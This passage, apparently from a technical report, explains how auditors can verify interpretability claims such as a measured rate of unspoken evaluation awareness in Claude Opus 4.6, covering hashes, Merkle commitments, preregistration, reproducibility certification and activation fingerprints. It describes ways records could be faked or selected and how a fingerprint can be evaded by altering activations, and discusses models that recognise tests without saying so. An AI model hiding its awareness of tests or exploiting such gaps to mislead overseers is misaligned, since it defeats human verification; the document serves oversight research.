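| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Verbalizer | Grader |
| Temperature | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-k; top-p | Off; 0.95 | Off; off | No effect at temperature 0 |
| Seed | One per transcript | One per draw | No effect at temperature 0 |
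| Length limit | 8,000 tokens | 500 tokens | 10 tokens |
| Draws | One per task | One per activation; four more for a random tenth of activations | One per explanation |
| Rule for combining | None | Only the first draw counts towards the rate | Flag the transcript if any of 50 grades is "aware" |
| Number format | bfloat16 | bfloat16 | Unknown |
| Batching | Sizes not kept; activations come from a later pass over the stored tokens, with batch-invariant kernels | Batch-invariant kernels | Unknown |
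| Hardware and software | GPU model and count; all versions | GPU model and count; all versions | Public interface, with model version and date |

The extra draws measure how often the verbalizer's randomness changes a grade. They add about 4 million tokens for 400 transcripts, whereas four more draws on every activation would add 40 million. The grader in this example runs on a public interface, where the developer cannot control the batch size, so its grades may vary slightly even at temperature 0. Grading a sample of explanations twice would show how much the grades vary.

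The control transcripts need the same settings as the test transcripts. Suppose a developer drew two explanations per activation for the test transcripts and counted a mention in either one, but drew only one per activation for the controls. If false alarms occurred independently in 0.1% of explanations, the procedure would flag about 9.5% of the test transcripts and 4.9% of the controls even if the model never suspected anything. That 4.6-point difference is nearly as large as the five-point margin in the rewritten claim.

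## Protecting the record from alteration and selection

A developer can fill in every field of the record and still mislead an auditor by changing a file after the measurement or leaving out runs that came out badly. Police laboratories have rules against altering digital files because such files are so easy to change, but those rules help much less with omitted runs.

### Borrowing the rules of digital forensics

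ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012) divides the handling of evidence into four processes. Identification means searching for evidence and documenting it, collection means gathering the devices that contain it, acquisition means copying the data, and preservation means keeping the data in its original condition.

The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a body of forensic specialists, gives more practical advice. Under SWGDE's *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Acquisition*, examiners change the source as little as possible, check the copy's hash, document any errors and log every handover. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Computer Forensic Examinations* adds that they should archive the first copy before anyone examines the data, and keep custody records for derived files too. Most of this carries over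 to activations:

| Forensic rule | Step for an activation record |
|---|---|
| Identify the evidence and document it | Before the run, list every file it will produce, including error logs |
| Collect the devices that hold it | Lock the model checkpoint, reader and grader prompt so that nobody can overwrite them |
| Acquire a copy and hash it | Have the capture software save the activations and hash the file immediately |
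| Preserve the original | Keep the unscaled activations in storage that allows reading but not writing |
| Work on a verified copy | Scale, compress and verbalize a copy whose hash matches the original's |
| Log every handover | Note the file and its hash, the giver, the receiver, the time and the purpose |
| Document errors | Keep the logs of crashed and interrupted runs |

Activations exist only while the model runs, so a saved copy can't be checked against a source device, and the first file has to serve as the original. Recomputing them from the stored tokens may give slightly different numbers. ISO/IEC calls a process repeatable if it gives the same result in the same environment, and reproducible if it gives the same result in a different one. A capture with batch-invariant kernels is therefore repeatable but not necessarily reproducible.

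The larger difference is that police take a computer away from a suspect, whereas a developer creates the evidence, stores it and benefits from what it shows. *Digital Evidence Preservation* (Guttman, White and Walraven, 2022) recommends storing hashes where the people who handle the evidence cannot change them. For a developer, that means giving the hashes to an outsider.

An auditor should also hash a developer's files as they arrive, archive them and work on another copy. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Evidence Collection*, a 2025 draft, recommends the same steps for data handed over by a third party such as a cloud provider. They protect the files only from the moment of delivery.

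### Hashes, commitments and timestamps

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, which is 32 bytes long for the common function SHA-256. Changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. With the older functions MD5 and SHA-1, a dishonest developer could prepare two versions of a file that share a hash and choose between them later.

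Accidental corruption can also make a hash check fail. A single flipped bit in the 330 MB of activations behind the rewritten claim would cause the whole file to fail. Guttman and colleagues suggest keeping backup copies and hashing files in blocks. If the developer hashes each transcript's activations separately, a storage fault casts doubt on one transcript instead of all 400.

Publishing a plain hash can reveal the data. If a file contains only a grade, anyone can hash the words "aware" and "not aware" and see which one matches. A salted commitment prevents this by hashing the data together with a long random number, called the salt:

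*c = H(data ‖ salt)*

Here *H* is the hash function and *‖* means joining the two pieces end to end. The developer publishes *c* now and reveals the data and the salt later, and the auditor recomputes *c* to check them. Until then, outsiders cannot guess the data and the developer cannot swap it. *Mandato* (2026), a design for logging what AI agents do, uses commitments for sensitive values so that the operator can disclose them later if necessary. A developer could treat user conversations the same way.

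A trusted timestamp establishes the date of a record. The developer sends the record's hash to an independent authority, which adds the time and signs the result without seeing the data. *Mandato* combines timestamps with a hash chain, in which each record's hash also covers the previous hash, so changing an old record invalidates every later hash. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes a similar log but acknowledges that someone who controls the storage could change a record and recompute the whole chain. The developer can guard against this by regularly depositing the latest hash with an outside party. Guttman and colleagues consider email good enough for this and think a blockchain would be too much work for most evidence units.

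### Checking one transcript among 1,024

A Merkle tree lets a developer commit to many files with one hash and later open any one of them. Suppose there are 1,024 transcripts, each stored with its activations. The software makes a salted commitment to each, then hashes neighbouring commitments in pairs, which leaves 512 hashes. It repeats the pairing until, after ten rounds, a single hash remains, called the root. The developer sends the auditor the root and the number of transcripts.

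If the auditor later asks for transcript 37, the developer supplies it with its salt and ten hashes. The auditor computes the commitment to transcript 37 and adds in the ten hashes one at a time:

| Step | The supplied hash covers | The auditor's result then covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 37–38 |
| 2 | 39–40 | 37–40 |
| 3 | 33–36 | 33–40 |
| 4 | 41–48 | 33–48 |
| 5 | 49–64 | 33–64 |
| 6 | 1–32 | 1–64 |
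| 7 | 65–128 | 1–128 |
| 8 | 129–256 | 1–256 |
| 9 | 257–512 | 1–512 |
| 10 | 513–1,024 | 1–1,024 |

If the last result equals the root, transcript 37 was in the set when the developer sent the root. The ten hashes take 320 bytes, and because of the salts they reveal nothing about the other 1,023 transcripts. Doubling the set adds one hash to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a log of 80 million events needs a proof of about 3 KB.

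In *MemMark* (2026), a system for tracing the memory of AI agents, each record includes its own list of hashes, so anyone can still verify it against the root even if other records are lost. A developer could therefore delete a user's conversation on request, and the rest of the log would remain verifiable.

The root fixes the contents of each of the 1,024 places, and an auditor should count the developer's refusal to open any of them as a failure. But the auditor cannot tell from the tree whether the developer left out a 1,025th transcript.

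### The limit of a hash

A hash shows that data has not changed since someone hashed it. It is no evidence that the data was true at that moment.

A developer could run a smaller model, label its activations as Opus 4.6's and hash them a second later, and every hash, timestamp and Merkle proof would still be valid. *AuditWeave* states the same limit for its own log, which assumes honest recording at the time of capture. Guttman and colleagues recommend hashing evidence as close to collection as possible, which leaves less time for tampering but does not help if the capture software falsifies the data. Sealed hardware is one way to address false recording at capture.

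### Why selection is the larger risk

A developer can report results selectively without falsifying any entry in the record. Suppose a developer tries 20 combinations of reader, layer and prompt, and each has an independent 5% chance of giving a striking result when there is nothing to find. At least one will do so 64% of the time, and the developer can then publish an authentic record of only that one.

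Twenty is a low number. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that choices of prompt, model, decoding settings, retries, parsing and metric multiply, so three options for each would allow 729 analyses. In the Opus 4.6 measurement, five layers, four grader prompts and three rules for combining grades would give 60 rates from the same transcripts. An outsider who sees one rate can't tell whether anyone computed the other 59. Sparse autoencoders make this worse because they have thousands of features to test. According to *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), none of the usual ways of validating features controls the share of false discoveries.

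*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some brain regions seemed to respond because the standard analysis tested many regions without correcting for their number. The paper gets a similar result from an untrained language model with random weights. The model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual significance level, and a probe also had some success at predicting this.

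Correcting for the number of tests removes the false correlations. Other cases are harder because the effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a random network, so the paper recommends repeating the analysis on a randomised version of the model. An auditor without the weights can't do that, so the developer should include the result in the record.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) provides the best measurement of how much these choices matter. Mahale searched the small open model GPT-2 for circuits, which are sets of connections that supposedly produce a behaviour. The model's task was to complete sentences with the correct one of two names. Mahale varied seven choices, such as the search method and the metric, using only settings from published software. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and a fixed program turned each circuit into a one-line claim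 about how the model works.

Two randomly chosen combinations of settings led to different claims 73% of the time. The most common claim (41% of combinations) attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the next (28%) to the late layers. Fixing the metric, the most influential choice, reduced disagreement only to 59%. A developer who preferred either answer could therefore reach it with settings that an expert would accept.

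Part of this disagreement comes from the circuits' different sizes. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the claim, 27% of pairs still disagreed. The circuits were also more consistent than random ones of the same size, so the method does find something. The study covers one old model and one task, and does not show how much results from probes or natural language autoencoders would vary.

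Selection can also happen in good faith. NIST's *Digital Investigation Techniques* (2022) notes that two forensic examiners may find different subsets of the relevant information because there are several ways to search for it.

### Registering, counting and drawing at random

The usual remedy is to register the analysis before running it. The developer writes down the claim with all its definitions, as in the rewritten claim about Opus 4.6, and gets the document timestamped. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives a good reason to include a numerical threshold. If the claim misses the threshold, researchers cannot quietly replace it with a weaker claim.

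Some interpretability researchers already preregister their analyses. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) ran a pilot on 40 neurons, then fixed the comparison and the statistical test and wrote out three possible outcomes before extending the pilot to 400. It also lists the analyses that were not registered. Mahale drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each direction the result might take, and kept an append-only file of deviations from the plan. Each entry records whether Mahale made the decision before or after seeing the affected result, which an auditor would otherwise have to guess.

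A timestamp proves that the plan existed on a certain date, but a developer could have run the analysis privately first and then registered what worked. Registration is therefore much stronger evidence if the plan applies to data that does not exist yet, such as transcripts sampled after registration.

The developer should also commit to the full log before looking at the results. The capture software can add every transcript, activation and explanation to a Merkle tree and send the root to the auditor before grading begins. In the earlier example, a developer raised a rate from 8% to 16% by dropping 200 unflagged transcripts. If the auditor had held a root covering all 400 transcripts, they would have noticed that half were missing.

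Counting attempts lets the auditor allow for luck. A simple method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of attempts, so with 60 attempts a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.0008. The correction is too strict when the attempts overlap, as 60 rates computed from the same transcripts would. It also depends on an honest count, and an analyst can copy the files to another machine and run experiments there that the log won't record.

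An audit depends less on the developer's honesty when the auditor chooses the inputs. *OVIG* (2026), a design for checking AI training, randomly selects the parts to verify only after the provider has posted its commitments. For an interpretability finding, the developer would first commit to the checkpoint, layer, reader, grader and counting rule, and the auditor would then choose the test prompts. If the developer had tuned those settings to a favourable set of transcripts, the effect should shrink on the new ones. However, the auditor has to draw the prompts from the population named in the claim.

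### A plan to hash models and hold them in escrow

A proposal posted on an online forum in 2026 starts from the problem that "Model 4.5" today and "Model 4.5" tomorrow may be different models. It has three steps:

1. The developer includes a hash of each deployed snapshot in the model's name, and runs the model in a way that others could later repeat exactly.
2. Sealed hardware makes an unalterable record of the tests behind the system card, with complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
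3. The developer places an identical copy of the model in escrow and commits to a schedule for releasing it, for example once public models surpass it on every tracked risk. Anyone can then check the hash and the transcripts.

For interpretability, the hash would establish which checkpoint the record refers to, and the recorded transcripts would be hard to alter. But the plan does not mention activations, readers or graders. A finding like the one about Opus 4.6 would also need hashes and escrowed copies of the verbalizer, the reconstructor and the grader. Recording one run in full also does not show how many other runs the developer made.

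Escrow would eventually give outsiders more than any other measure discussed so far. With the weights and the stored tokens, they could capture the activations themselves, try other layers and apply better readers. But they would have to wait until public models had overtaken the escrowed model. The decision to deploy it would be long past by then, so the prospect of a later check could only deter false claims. The proposal is also only a sketch, with no working system.

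### ReplayAudit

A customer who pays another company to fine-tune a model can't easily tell whether the company did the agreed training. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, built a system to check this:

1. The customer and the company fix the starting model, the data and the training settings.
2. At every training step, the company makes a salted commitment to a record of that step. Every few steps it also saves a full checkpoint.
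3. When training ends, the company seals the records by giving the auditor a Merkle root that covers them all.
4. Only then does a random draw choose the steps to check.
5. The auditor loads the nearest earlier checkpoint, repeats the training from there and compares the results bit for bit.

The last step is necessary because, as Xia and colleagues put it, sealing "does not make submitted telemetry truthful". They tested the system on a 7-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps, with three faults planted in advance. Of the ten steps drawn, the software accepted the first seven it checked and rejected the eighth, where the record gave the size of the weight update as zero and the replay gave about 0.085. Separate checks aimed at the other two faults, a false loss figure and a skipped update, caught both.

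Making the commitments and saving checkpoints added less than 1% to training time. Exact replay also required deterministic kernels, which slowed the 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%, depending on text length. The auditor can concentrate on steps with unusual reported values. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but raised it by 38% in a test with skipped updates, because the skipped updates did not stand out. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used their knowledge of where the faults were to set the number of checks.

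ReplayAudit covers how a company trained a model, not what anyone later observed inside it. A developer might use it to document the training of a verbalizer, although Xia and colleagues tested it only on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. ReplayAudit gives the auditor the model, the checkpoints and the training data, so it does not suit an auditor who lacks the weights. The seal covers one training run and does not show how many others, if any, the developer abandoned.

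Sealing, drawing and replaying, in that order, would work for activations too. Replay should be simpler because it needs only the weights, the stored tokens and the run settings for a single pass, with no record of the training state. Someone with access to the weights would still have to run it.

### How US courts treat hashed records

Under Rule 902(14) of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, in effect since December 2017, a qualified person can certify in writing that a copy of electronic data matches the original, usually after comparing their hashes. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time and Money* (2016) gives the example of a technician who copies a suspect's phone in San Diego and sends the copy to a colleague in Atlanta to examine. The San Diego technician does not have to testify unless the other side disputes the copying.

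The certificate authenticates the copy but does not make its contents true. If a text message on the phone repeats a friend's claim to have seen the defendant shoot someone, the defence can still object to it as hearsay. Similarly, certifying a file of activations would not settle whether the model suspected a test.

A companion rule, 902(13), covers records from an electronic process that "produces an accurate result". A technician can certify that a server log meets this standard, but it would be hard to certify a verbalizer because its explanations contain some false statements.

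The proposed Rule 707 would apply the reliability standard for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee sent it back for further study in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it could not take effect for more than three years. Until then, a judge deciding whether to admit a verbalizer's explanation must rely on the general rules of evidence.

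## What an auditor can recompute without the weights

Files that nobody has altered can still contain a wrong sum or a badly graded explanation. An auditor finds such errors by repeating the calculations from whatever the developer has released. The rewritten claim about Opus 4.6, which compares 200 test transcripts with 200 ordinary coding sessions, allows four checks:

| Check | What the developer releases | Errors it can catch | What stays on trust |
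|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the rate from the grades | Every grade and label, the counting rule | Wrong sums, the wrong unit of counting | The grades |
| Grade the explanations again | The explanations, the grader's prompt and version | Altered or overly generous grades | That the explanations came from the activations |
| Run the reader on the activations | The activations, the reader and its settings | Invented or altered reader output | That the activations came from Opus 4.6 |
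| Repeat the method on an open model | Code and training recipe | A recipe that does not work or lacks a step | Everything specific to Opus 4.6 |

### Recomputing rates and grades

The 20,000 yes-or-no grades for the 400 transcripts fit in a file of under a megabyte. With a similar file for Mythos Preview, an auditor could have counted by branch and by investigation to determine whether "transcript" in the 29% figure meant a branch or an investigation.

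Developers rarely release such files. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) looked at public claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original. None of the 16 eligible sources had released item-by-item results for the tasks in its own claim, although three had done so for other tasks.

Regrading the explanations takes more work, but an auditor can do it without access to Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the grader's prompt, so an auditor can run it on the same grader model, try a different one, or read a sample themselves. The developer may hesitate to release the explanations because they sometimes quote the original text word for word, which could expose private work from the ordinary coding sessions.

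### When the reader is confidential too

A linear probe for 8,192-dimensional activations has 8,193 parameters, so a developer can release it easily. An auditor who applies it to the stored activations should get the reported scores, up to any error from lossy compression.

An auditor cannot run this check on a natural language autoencoder, because its verbalizer is a retrained copy of the confidential model. Even with all 20,000 activations, the auditor could not turn them into explanations.

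The developer could run the verbalizer on its own servers and let the auditor submit activations, but the auditor would have to trust that the server runs the stated verbalizer. Another option is to translate the activations for a public reader. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) trained small adapters that convert activations from several open models into a form that the public autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B can read. A classifier trained on that autoencoder's normal explanations recognised behavioural information 95.3% of the time. It scored 88.2% to 94.4% on explanations of translated activations from most models, and 84.9% on those from OLMo.

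Someone, probably the developer, would first have to train an adapter on the closed model's activations. The resulting explanations would also differ from the ones Anthropic graded. They could support or undermine the finding, but they could not confirm that Anthropic's verbalizer produced the text in the record.

### What a reproducibility package contains

To make these checks practical, a developer can assemble a package with everything needed to repeat a calculation. Economists have done this for years. cascad's *Guidelines for authors* (2019), written by a French agency that certifies research results, ask for the data or directions for getting it, the code for every table and figure, software versions, hardware, running time and step-by-step instructions. An interpretability package should also contain expected outputs and tolerances:

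| Part | Example for the Opus 4.6 claim |
|---|---|
| Data | Token IDs, explanations and grades, with a list of anything withheld |
| Code | One script for each reported number |
| Environment | Software versions, processor type, memory, running time |
| Expected outputs | Both rates, and the number of flagged explanations in each transcript |
| Tolerances | None for counts; a numerical limit for probe scores; a maximum share of changed grades |

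The developer should set the tolerances before anyone runs the package, because people who have seen the results may be tempted to excuse whatever difference appears. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), a study of how language models predict their opponents in games, declares a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ for one calculation and reports a largest difference of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. A tolerance that strict suits arithmetic on stored numbers, but not explanations sampled from a language model.

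The archive for ReplayAudit, a system for checking outsourced training, has 1,689 source files. It lists the locations and hashes of 172 large checkpoint and state files but does not include them. Xia and colleagues explain that a reader can recompute results from the stored evidence with the archive alone, but needs the missing files and compatible hardware to repeat the training steps.

Running a package can reveal errors that reading the paper would miss. For *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that reruns interpretability research and tried it on 30 projects, 20 of them produced by other AI agents. Over 90% of the 30 projects had at least one reproducibility failure. Many were mundane, such as missing packages or mismatched array sizes. In one project, a reported correlation of 0.66 came out as 0.72 because the original analysis had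 used only some of the examples, for no stated reason. The agent agreed with human experts on more than 80% of its judgements. Versions that could only read the report, or could see the code but not run it, agreed on about 45%.

### Available, evaluated, reproduced, replicated

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, awards badges to papers whose data and code have passed certain checks. ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, bases its own criteria on them:

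| Badge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Available | The files are in a permanent public archive |
| Evaluated | Reviewers found the files documented, consistent, complete and able to run |
| Reproduced | Another team got the main results using the authors' files |
| Replicated | Another team got the main results without the authors' files |

Older badges can mislead because ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated". ISO/IEC's forensic guidelines use "reproducible" in a third sense.

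Each badge is a separate award, and "available" is a weak one, since ETAPS can give it to files that partly contradict the paper. For "reproduced", IEEE S&P's *Badges*, the rules of a security conference, requires results close enough to support the main claims, but not identical numbers, and lets authors propose a smaller version of a long experiment. sysartifacts' *Results*, a list from computer systems research, has 44 papers with available files, 42 with working files and only 21 with reproduced results, though some of the others may not have applied for the "reproduced" badge.

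An auditor who recomputes the Opus 4.6 rate from Anthropic's grades has reproduced only the calculation. The measurement also includes running Opus 4.6 and capturing its activations, which an outsider without access to the model cannot reproduce or replicate. A developer that advertises a finding as "reproduced" should therefore say which steps the other team repeated.

### How cascad certifies results from secret data

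Economists often work with tax or company records that they are not allowed to share. *TRACE* (Vilhuber, 2026) reports that 62% of the 384 papers assessed by the American Economic Association's data editor in 2025 used restricted data. The editor's team got private access to the data for 45% of those restricted-data papers.

cascad offers another way to check such papers. Christophe Pérignon and Christophe Hurlin founded it in 2019 as a nonprofit, and it works with CASD, a French centre that hosts confidential government data. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* describes the procedure:

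1. The researcher sends cascad the paper, the code and a file listing the datasets and software versions.
2. CASD sets up a virtual machine with the code and the confidential data, separate from the one used for the research.
3. A reviewer accredited by France's statistical secrecy committee runs the code and compares the results with the paper's tables and figures.
4. The researcher receives a certificate, and the code normally goes into a public archive.

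The process should take at most four weeks, and cascad charges €500. CASD pays for the secure environment the first time a project uses it and charges €2,000 after that. CASD says the two organisations have completed more than 30 certifications.

Recomputing results is hard even with the original code. cascad reran the code of 168 research teams that had all analysed the same financial data, and got exactly the original results only 52% of the time. According to Pérignon's *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility*, rebuilding the original computing environment is the hardest task apart from getting access to restricted data. When cascad works for a journal, it reports any differences and the journal's editor decides whether they matter.

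A similar body could check interpretability findings. It would receive the activations, the verbalizer and the grader in a secure environment, run the developer's code and publish a certificate. This would get around the problem of the confidential reader. But reviewers would need far more computing power than economists do, and might have to borrow the developer's machines.

The larger difference is where the data comes from. CASD's data comes from outside bodies such as the French statistics institute, which have no stake in a particular paper. An AI developer produces its own activations, so the certificate would cover the calculations run on them but not how they were captured.

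Vilhuber adds that existing certificates leave important questions open, such as whether the authors influenced the check or whether the reviewer changed the code. In TRACE, the framework he presents, the certifying organisation signs a machine-readable record of the files before and after each step. This record can confirm that the supplied code created an output file, but not that the package is complete or the analysis correct.

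### Repeating the method on an open model

Anthropic has released code for training natural language autoencoders, along with trained ones for open models. Hugging Face's public *NLA Models* page has pairs for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B to download. The smaller pair for Qwen2.5-7B is a good example of a package because its description, Hugging Face's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, specifies the layer, the two public training datasets and an expected FVE of 0.752, and links to code with worked examples. An auditor can run the pair on similar text and check whether the FVE is close to 0.752. The description gives no tolerance, so the auditor has to choose one.

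Auditors without suitable hardware can run Anthropic's autoencoders for Gemma and Llama on Neuronpedia, a public platform for interpretability tools. Neuronpedia allows each user 120 requests an hour, with up to 16 tokens per request. At that rate, 20,000 explanations would take at least ten and a half hours.

Others have trained new autoencoders with this method. One independent developer adapted the released code for a much smaller model (*Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, Hugging Face). Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, followed the recipe on Qwen3-8B with three random seeds. Both researchers have ties to Anthropic, so their test is not fully independent. In their experiments, Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a writer's native language, or the period of a book, from the explanations of its activations than from the text itself.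 This is good evidence that the explanations can bring out information the model has but does not report well.

But the same test does not work on Claude Opus 4.8, which is much more accurate than Qwen3-8B from the text alone, so the explanations add little. A match in FVE is not enough either, because in Bazzani and Mossing's runs, scores on two tests fell after the first 100 training steps while reconstruction kept improving.

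An auditor who gets the published recipe to work on an open model learns that it can work and that no essential step is missing, but can't tell from this whether Anthropic used the wrong checkpoint for Opus 4.6 or whether its verbalizer trained badly. The recipes for the open models and Claude also differ. In the main training stage, half the activations for the open-model autoencoders came from chat data, while about 5% of those for the Claude autoencoders came from chat-style transcripts.

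Model size may matter as well. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reused autoencoders on lightly retrained versions of four open models, and reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest. Anthropic also relies on reusing autoencoders across model versions, and its models are probably larger still.

### How many records to check

Regrading 20,000 explanations by machine is affordable, but a human expert can read only a sample. If a share *p* of the records is wrong, the probability that *n* random checks miss every error is

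*(1 − p)ⁿ*

With 5% of the records wrong, 60 checks miss them all with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Rarer errors need many more checks:

| Share of records that are wrong | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The total number of records hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. But the sample must be random, and the developer must commit to the records before learning which ones the auditor will check.

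A few false grades can decide the result because one flagged explanation in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. Suppose the true rate is 4% in both groups. To create a five-point gap, a dishonest developer has to flag ten more of the 200 test transcripts, which takes ten false grades among 10,000. Sixty random checks would miss all ten 94% of the time. The auditor should instead concentrate on the grades marked "aware", since all ten false grades must be among them. If the developer claims that awareness is absent, the errors that matter are among the grades marked "not aware", which are far more numerous.

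Honest graders also disagree. Anthropic's researchers and their grader differed on 3% of explanations. At that rate, an auditor who checks 60 explanations has an 84% chance of finding at least one mismatch, so the auditor should decide in advance how many mismatches are too many.

### Letting the owner do most of the work

An auditor who wants to estimate a rate without help has to evaluate many cases. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how the model's owner can do most of this work even if the auditor does not trust the owner. Let *g* be the gap between the largest error the auditor must accept and the smallest error that should fail. The simplest version has four steps:

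1. The owner claims a rate.
2. The auditor randomly chooses about 1/*g*² cases.
3. The owner evaluates them all and sends back the answers.
4. The auditor checks that the answers average to the claimed rate, then evaluates about 1/*g* of the cases again, chosen at random.

If the claimed rate is off by more than the gap *g*, the owner has to misreport roughly a share *g* of the cases to make the average match. About 3/*g* random checks then catch at least one lie 95% of the time. For a *g* of 5%, that is 60 checks, as before. For a *g* of 1%, the owner needs 10,000 evaluations and the auditor needs 100, ignoring constant factors. Couteau and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. They also give a version that needs about as many evaluations but sends less data.

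The savings depend on where the cases come from. If a public program generates the test prompts, both sides can create them from a shared random seed, which could come from a lottery draw held after the owner has fixed the model. The owner would then evaluate the prompts once, and any number of auditors could check the answers. But generated prompts may not resemble real use. If the claim is about real conversations, the auditor has to collect about 1/*g*² of them, and Couteau and colleagues prove that help from the owner cannot reduce this number.

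The method works despite some disagreement between the two sides' graders, but only if *g* is more than twice the average disagreement. With 3% disagreement, *g* has to be above six percentage points, more than the five-point margin in the rewritten claim. The 3% figure is for single explanations, so the auditor would have to measure disagreement about whole transcripts separately.

The proof also assumes that the owner cannot change the model after learning the test cases, and that the auditor can evaluate a few cases independently. The second condition is easy to meet for grading explanations, but the full Opus 4.6 measurement requires running the model and the verbalizer on each case, so the auditor still needs some access to both. The method could reduce that access from hundreds or thousands of cases to a few dozen, perhaps run in a secure room.

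### An audit by query alone

An auditor can answer some questions about a model without any released files. In Liu and Yang's *Computation, not weight access* (2026), language models audited small neural networks (105 to 38,401 weights) that predicted whether simulated patients with a brain haemorrhage would die within a month. The researchers had planted a relationship in some networks, such as a sharp rise in risk above a certain laboratory value, and none in others.

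When it could run calculations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the planted relationship in all 39 runs that had one and raised no false alarm in 21 runs on networks without one. Liu and Yang also trained a network on records that left out some deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified this group in all six runs and raised one false alarm in six runs on an unbiased network.

Seeing the weights made no measurable difference to Astra's results, which were just as good when it could only submit patient data and get predictions back. When it could see the weights but couldn't run calculations, it became unreliable at 3,457 weights and found one type of relationship in only one of three runs.

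A simple search program also found the biased group, in under a second, though it placed the age limit at 70 instead of 65. Its designers knew what kind of group to look for, while Astra had to plan its own search.

These results are encouraging for auditors who can only query a model, but the networks had at most 20 inputs and the planted patterns were simple. An auditor can explore most of what such a network does, which is impossible for a language model that accepts any text. The planted patterns also affected the networks' predictions, whereas unspoken evaluation awareness may not change a model's output at all. If it doesn't, an auditor limited to queries can't detect it.

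## Proving that recorded activations came from the stated model

Even if an auditor can recompute every score in a record, the activations may have come from another checkpoint or been invented by the developer. The most direct check is replay, which means running the stored tokens through the model again and comparing the new activations with the recorded ones. Replay requires the weights, so the auditor needs either a trusted third party who has them or a cryptographic proof from the developer.

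### Replay by someone who has the weights

The third party could be a government institute, or an evaluator working in a secure room at the developer's offices. Replaying the text takes less computing time than generating it did, and Karvonen and colleagues cite a replay speed three to five times that of generation.

Different hardware and batch sizes change activations slightly, so the replayer has to decide how large a difference to accept. Several methods do this with fingerprints, short summaries of a model's internal state. Researchers designed them mainly for customers who suspect that a company is serving a cheaper model than the one advertised.

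*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest values in the model's final hidden layer, with their positions, and encodes them as a compact fingerprint. The replayer recomputes the values and checks whether the difference exceeds a fixed threshold. *TOPLOC* reports 100% accuracy at detecting changes to the model, the prompt or the number format. Karvonen and colleagues found that a single threshold for all models misses small changes such as quantization, which rounds a model's weights to fewer bits. When they fitted a threshold to each model, the fingerprint detected 4-bit quantization within a few tokens, so the fingerprint itself seems sound.

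*LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) uses the probabilities of the most likely next tokens instead. The fingerprints take about 250 to 313 KB per 10,000 tokens, and the replayer recomputes only ten tokens. This makes it efficient to check a service, but a match in the output probabilities does not authenticate a separate file of middle-layer activations. TOPLOC's final-layer values have the same limitation. For the Opus 4.6 finding, the fingerprint would have to come from the layer that the verbalizer reads.

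Activation-DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, could be used at that layer:

1. The two sides use a shared seed to generate a random projection matrix *P*, which turns an activation of thousands of numbers into a fingerprint of perhaps 32.
2. The developer computes the fingerprint *P · h* of each activation *h* and stores it.
3. The replayer runs the same tokens through a trusted copy of the model, gets the activation *h′*, and computes *P · h′*.
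4. The replayer measures the distance *‖P · h − P · h′‖* and averages it over several tokens.
5. If the average is above a threshold, the replayer rejects the record.

The projection roughly preserves distances, so activations that are far apart usually have fingerprints that are far apart. The replayer sets the threshold to allow for ordinary variation, which it estimates from the distances measured in genuine runs of the stated model on different processors and software.

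Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters. On the two smaller models, it detected 4-bit quantization from two output tokens with an AUROC above 0.999, counting only thresholds that wrongly flag at most 1% of honest batches. The largest model, whose honest runs varied more, needed about four tokens. A subtler change to that model, storing intermediate results for earlier tokens in 8 bits, took 16 to 20 tokens to detect.

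For an interpretability record, the auditor should also choose the seed only after the developer has committed to the activation file. If an activation has 8,192 numbers and the fingerprint has 32, the stored activation can be altered in 8,160 independent directions without changing the fingerprint. A developer who knew *P* in advance could use those directions to push a probe's score below the alarm threshold. If the replayer can see the full file, it can compare the activations directly and doesn't need fingerprints.

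### Genuine activations from edited text

A match shows that the model computes these activations when it processes this text, but not that the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, run the correct model over it and get a perfect match.

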